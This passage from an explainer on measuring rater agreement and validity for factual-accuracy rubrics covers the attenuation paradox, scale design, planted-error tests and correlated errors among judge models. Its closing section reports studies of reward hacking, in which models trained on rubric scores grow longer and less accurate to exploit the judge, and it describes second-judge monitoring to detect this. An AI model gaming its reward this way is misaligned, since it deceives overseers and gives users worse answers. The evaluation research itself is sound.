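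Disagreement can also show which verdicts are uncertain. Allen and colleagues tested how often laypeople's average rating ranked a true article above one that wasn't. Large groups did this 90% to 92% of the time for articles on which the three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74% to 78% of the time for articles on which they had disagreed. A team that kept only the fact-checkers' majority label couldn't have known that some labels were less certain than others.

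A team can often find out why its raters disagree. It can have the same raters score the same responses again later, since raters who contradict their earlier scores are adding noise. It can give both sides the same evidence and see whether their scores converge. It can also compare scores across the panel's political groups, but a split along party lines could come from a difference in values or from resistance to a fact, and someone has to look at the evidence to tell which.

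The two-step rubric lets a team preserve economists' disagreement about (e) and still correct raters' mistakes. The economists' disagreement should stay in the reference material until better evidence arrives. But if raters disagree about whether the response *reported* that disagreement, the team should correct those who missed it, because the response either mentioned the conflicting studies or it didn't.

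## Whether higher agreement means better measurement

Clearer rules, merged levels and smaller units can all bring raters' scores closer together. That doesn't guarantee the scores measure accuracy better, because raters can agree on the wrong thing.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a case in which raters agreed almost perfectly on a question that didn't apply. In an older set of chatbot conversations, three researchers had judged whether each reply made good use of a fact that the chatbot had received. For 18 of the replies in the sample, there was no such fact, yet the majority verdict was "yes" on all 18 and unanimous on 17. The raters' instructions may have told them to pass such replies automatically, but anyone who took a "yes" to mean that the reply used a fact would be wrong all 18 times.

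Agreement also rises when raters rely on the same irrelevant cue. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge model's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The same model works for people if $T$ is an answer's accuracy, $B$ is a bias that all the raters share, and $\epsilon$ is each rater's own noise:

$$\text{score} = T + B + \epsilon.$$

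If the three parts are independent and have variances $V_T$, $V_B$ and $V_\epsilon$, then

$$\text{correlation between raters} = \frac{V_T + V_B}{V_T + V_B + V_\epsilon}, \qquad \text{correlation with accuracy} = \sqrt{\frac{V_T}{V_T + V_B + V_\epsilon}}.$$

Suppose $V_T$ and $V_\epsilon$ are both 1 and there is no shared bias. The raters' scores correlate at 0.50 with one another and at 0.71 with accuracy. The team then adds a rule that longer answers get the benefit of the doubt, which halves $V_\epsilon$ but introduces a shared length bias with a variance of 1. The raters' scores now correlate at 0.80 with one another but at 0.63 with accuracy. The length bias raises reliability because it consistently separates the answers, but it separates them by length rather than accuracy.

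Even a very large panel's correlation with accuracy could never exceed 0.71 with the new rule, whereas it would approach 1 without it.

### The attenuation paradox

Higher agreement can make scores less informative even when raters share no bias. The psychologist Jane Loevinger described this problem in educational and psychological tests in 1954 and called it the attenuation paradox. Making a test more reliable improves its validity up to a point, after which further gains in reliability can reduce validity.

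Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, describes a test whose questions are all equally hard. If the questions were perfectly reliable, each person would get either all of them right or all of them wrong, so an examiner would learn no more from a hundred questions than from one. Some inconsistency in their answers would spread people across the scores in between. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, calculated that scores on a 100-question test match true ability best when the questions correlate with one another at less than 0.3.

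Raters who give yes-or-no verdicts correspond to the questions. Suppose that ten raters in the earlier bell-curve model make independent errors, and each accepts the half of the answers that seem better. The last two columns show the correlation between their verdicts and true accuracy.

| Kappa between two raters | One rater | Average of ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
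| 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The panel does best when kappa is about 0.5. At that level, nearly all raters accept an excellent answer and about half accept a middling one, so the average verdict separates the two. With perfect agreement, all ten raters give each answer the same verdict, so the panel can only sort answers into accepted and rejected.

The attenuation paradox is no reason to want careless raters. A single rater's verdicts keep improving as agreement rises to its maximum, so the paradox doesn't affect a project that has one rater per answer. Too little agreement also does much more harm than too much. Tucker drew a similar practical conclusion, which Engelhard quotes in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993): "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

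Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, thought people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real testing. He argued that the usual correlation is the wrong measure and that a curvilinear one should replace it. This change shrinks the paradox but doesn't remove it. He considered the basic question to be how well a test discriminates for a particular decision. Ten raters who agree perfectly are ideal if the only decision is whether an answer belongs in the better half, but they don't help rank the answers within that half.

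The choice of test answers can have a similar effect. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated a 40-question test on groups with wider and wider ranges of ability. Reliability kept rising, but the raw scores' correlation with ability eventually fell because people of very different ability got similar scores. A team that tests its rubric on a mix of excellent and terrible answers could get high agreement without learning whether its raters can tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

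### When merging levels hides a difference

Merging levels is a more common way to raise agreement while losing information. Suppose systems P and Q each answer 100 questions, 70 of them accurately. P's other 30 answers are partly accurate, and Q's are inaccurate. On a strict two-level scale, all 60 flawed answers count as inaccurate, so both systems score 0.70. A three-level scale with half credit for "partly accurate" gives P $(70 + 15)/100 = 0.85$ and leaves Q at 0.70.

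The third level is worth having only if raters can apply it. In the table below, raters always recognise an accurate answer but may confuse partly accurate answers with inaccurate ones.

| Scale | P's score | Q's score | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Three levels, flawed answers always labelled correctly | 0.85 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Three levels, flawed answers labelled correctly 80% of the time | 0.82 | 0.73 | 90% |
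| Three levels, flawed answers labelled by guesswork | 0.78 | 0.78 | 85% |

A designer who looked only at agreement would choose two levels over the 80% case and miss a real nine-point difference between the systems. If the raters are guessing, two levels are better, because the middle level adds only noise. With one rater per answer, that noise would typically produce a gap of about two points between P and Q, in either direction.

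Overall agreement is 90% in the 80% case and 85% if raters are guessing, so it barely distinguishes the two. The gap is wider on the 60 flawed answers from both systems, where two raters would match 68% of the time in the 80% case and 50% if they were guessing. The sample has to include both systems because P's flawed answers all belong at the same level, and raters can't show that they distinguish two levels on those answers alone.

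### Evidence that a score measures accuracy

A team needs evidence from outside the ratings to find out whether the levels mean what they are supposed to. It can first test the rubric's coverage by having specialists list the errors in a sample of real answers and counting how many the rubric would penalise. For example, the four-check rubric for the Port Ansel answer catches the wrong number of workers but would miss an invented quotation from the mayor.

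In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the judge to check whether what the answer says is true had only 3.6%. About half the total weight was for stating a specific fact, so these rubrics do test knowledge. But an answer could state every listed fact, add several false ones and lose almost no points. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of its weight on what an answer contains and 22.5% on avoiding errors and other faults.

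Judges can also be compared with experts who have verified the answers, and they may agree with those experts much less than with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models from different companies apply the same rubrics. Each model matched the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The three had a macro F1 of 79% to 81% against the verdicts of medical and science experts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the agreement among the models would probably expect a higher F1.

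A score should also not depend on an answer's length or fluency. The most direct test is to have an editor shorten or polish some answers without changing any facts, then check whether their scores change. Correlations can also help. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same questions at successive stages of training. Answers that satisfied more of the rubric tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and somewhat more false claims (0.18). But the rubric score had almost no correlation with the *share* of claims that were false (−0.03), so it was almost useless as a guide to the error rate. However, these rubrics were meant to cover several qualities, including completeness, and not accuracy alone.

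To test raters with planted errors, the team takes 100 answers that experts have found flawless, changes one fact in each of 50, and has raters score all 100 without knowing which were altered. Suppose two raters flag only the same 20 altered answers. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they have missed 60% of the errors. The unaltered answers are needed to detect raters who catch every planted error by flagging everything. The errors should resemble mistakes that models make, since a minister's name swapped for a footballer's is easier to spot than a number that is slightly off.

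Benchmark developers often provide little evidence of this sort. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the papers. Their standard was generous because it could include an argument that the design better captured what users want. About a third of the papers (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others on similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

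These benchmarks range from coding to reasoning, and only 17.1% used judge models, so the rates may differ for factual accuracy rubrics. Bean and colleagues' classifications are also somewhat noisy. When they had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, the average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.52.

### Labels that measure something else

Teams often validate a judge model against human labels, which assumes that the labels measure what they are named for. Rao and Callison-Burch's study of rubric judges gives reasons to doubt this assumption for two widely used datasets. In one of them, HelpSteer2, people rated chatbot replies on five attributes, including correctness and helpfulness. The ratings for these two attributes had a correlation of 0.94 in the study's sample.

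Some correlation between correctness and helpfulness is natural, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. The correctness scale also covers missing facts, which make a reply less helpful too. But a reply can be true and still miss the point of the question, and a correlation of 0.94 would be unlikely if such replies were common. The correlation is also surprisingly high for human ratings, because independent errors in the two scores would have lowered it. Raters likely formed one overall impression of a reply and used it for both scores.

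The judge models' weighted kappa with the correctness labels was only 0.16 to 0.30. If the labels mostly record helpfulness, a judge could score badly against them despite checking facts carefully, or score well by rating helpfulness and ignoring facts. A team therefore can't tell from the kappa whether its judge checks facts carefully.

The other dataset, LFQA, contains answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. For factuality, 50 of 120 answers have the top human label, "entirely accurate", while one of the judges gave that rating to only 12 of 118. Some of the human labels look too high. For example, one answer claimed that SD cards don't need a power supply. Two of its three human raters called it entirely accurate and the third called it mostly accurate, but all five judges rated it lower, as "partially accurate".

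Across all of LFQA's criteria, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68.1% of the labels. No judge that read the answers did significantly better. Matching these labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess an answer's content.

### Judge models that make the same mistakes

Researchers who doubt their human labels may check one judge model against another. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models from different companies with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They expected such different designs to lead to different mistakes.

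On all seven datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. The study also took 84 cases in which Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident but disagreed with the label. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's answer. If the judges' errors were independent, about 50% would have matched. For the other decision model, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 48%.

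"Error" here means a mismatch with the human label, so the SD card verdicts count as five errors even though the judges seem to have been right. Some of the overlap probably comes from several judges correctly rejecting the same wrong label. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the human raters had learned. On essays by learners of English, for example, Jev and the three language models all gave much lower scores than the trained raters, who may have been comparing the essays with those of other learners. An independent expert would have to check the disputed cases to determine how many of the shared errors are real.

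Whatever the cause, a second judge model provides much less confirmation than a second independent rater would. No panel that combined the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member. More expensive models from the same companies mostly repeated the same errors.

Judges can also be consistent at a task they do poorly. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a framework for testing how well language models write and apply rubrics. Five models from 2024 scored texts from four datasets. The table shows how the models' scores correlated with people's when both used human-written rubrics.

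| Dataset | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|
| USR (conversation) | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| SumPubMed (biomedical summaries) | −0.09 to 0.30 |

Siro and colleagues conclude that judge models are less reliable on tasks that depend on facts and specialist knowledge. The biomedical results fit this. GPT-4o's scores with and without worked examples correlated at 0.73 with each other, but only at 0.30 and 0.14 with the human scores.

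There is less evidence that facts are the problem. The human ratings of the biomedical summaries covered readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, but not accuracy. The models also disagreed about almost everything in these summaries. When they all used a rubric that GPT-4o wrote, their ICC was 0.16 for accuracy and even lower for clarity (0.04) and conciseness (0.02). Long technical texts may be hard for these judges, or the summaries may have been too similar in quality to rank. Either way, a judge that does well on conversations needs a separate test before anyone relies on it for medical facts.

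### When a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric used only for measurement can have loopholes that few answers exploit, but a model trained to maximise its score will learn to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, using a judge that agreed with their panel of stronger models on 92% of criteria. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Without the rubrics, the panel's ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 for completeness and fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, while the answers nearly tripled in length. The panel's instructions did, however, favour short, accurate answers over long, flawed ones. Rewarding accuracy directly creates a different loophole. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a reward for factual precision alone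 raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because the model had added true but irrelevant facts. Adding a reward for relevance raised that share to 54.4% and kept precision at 68.1%. A team can watch for such problems by having a stronger judge also score the answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make their scores drift apart, so a widening gap suggests that the model is exploiting the weaker judge. If both judges use the same rubric, though, the gap won't reveal errors that the rubric never mentions.
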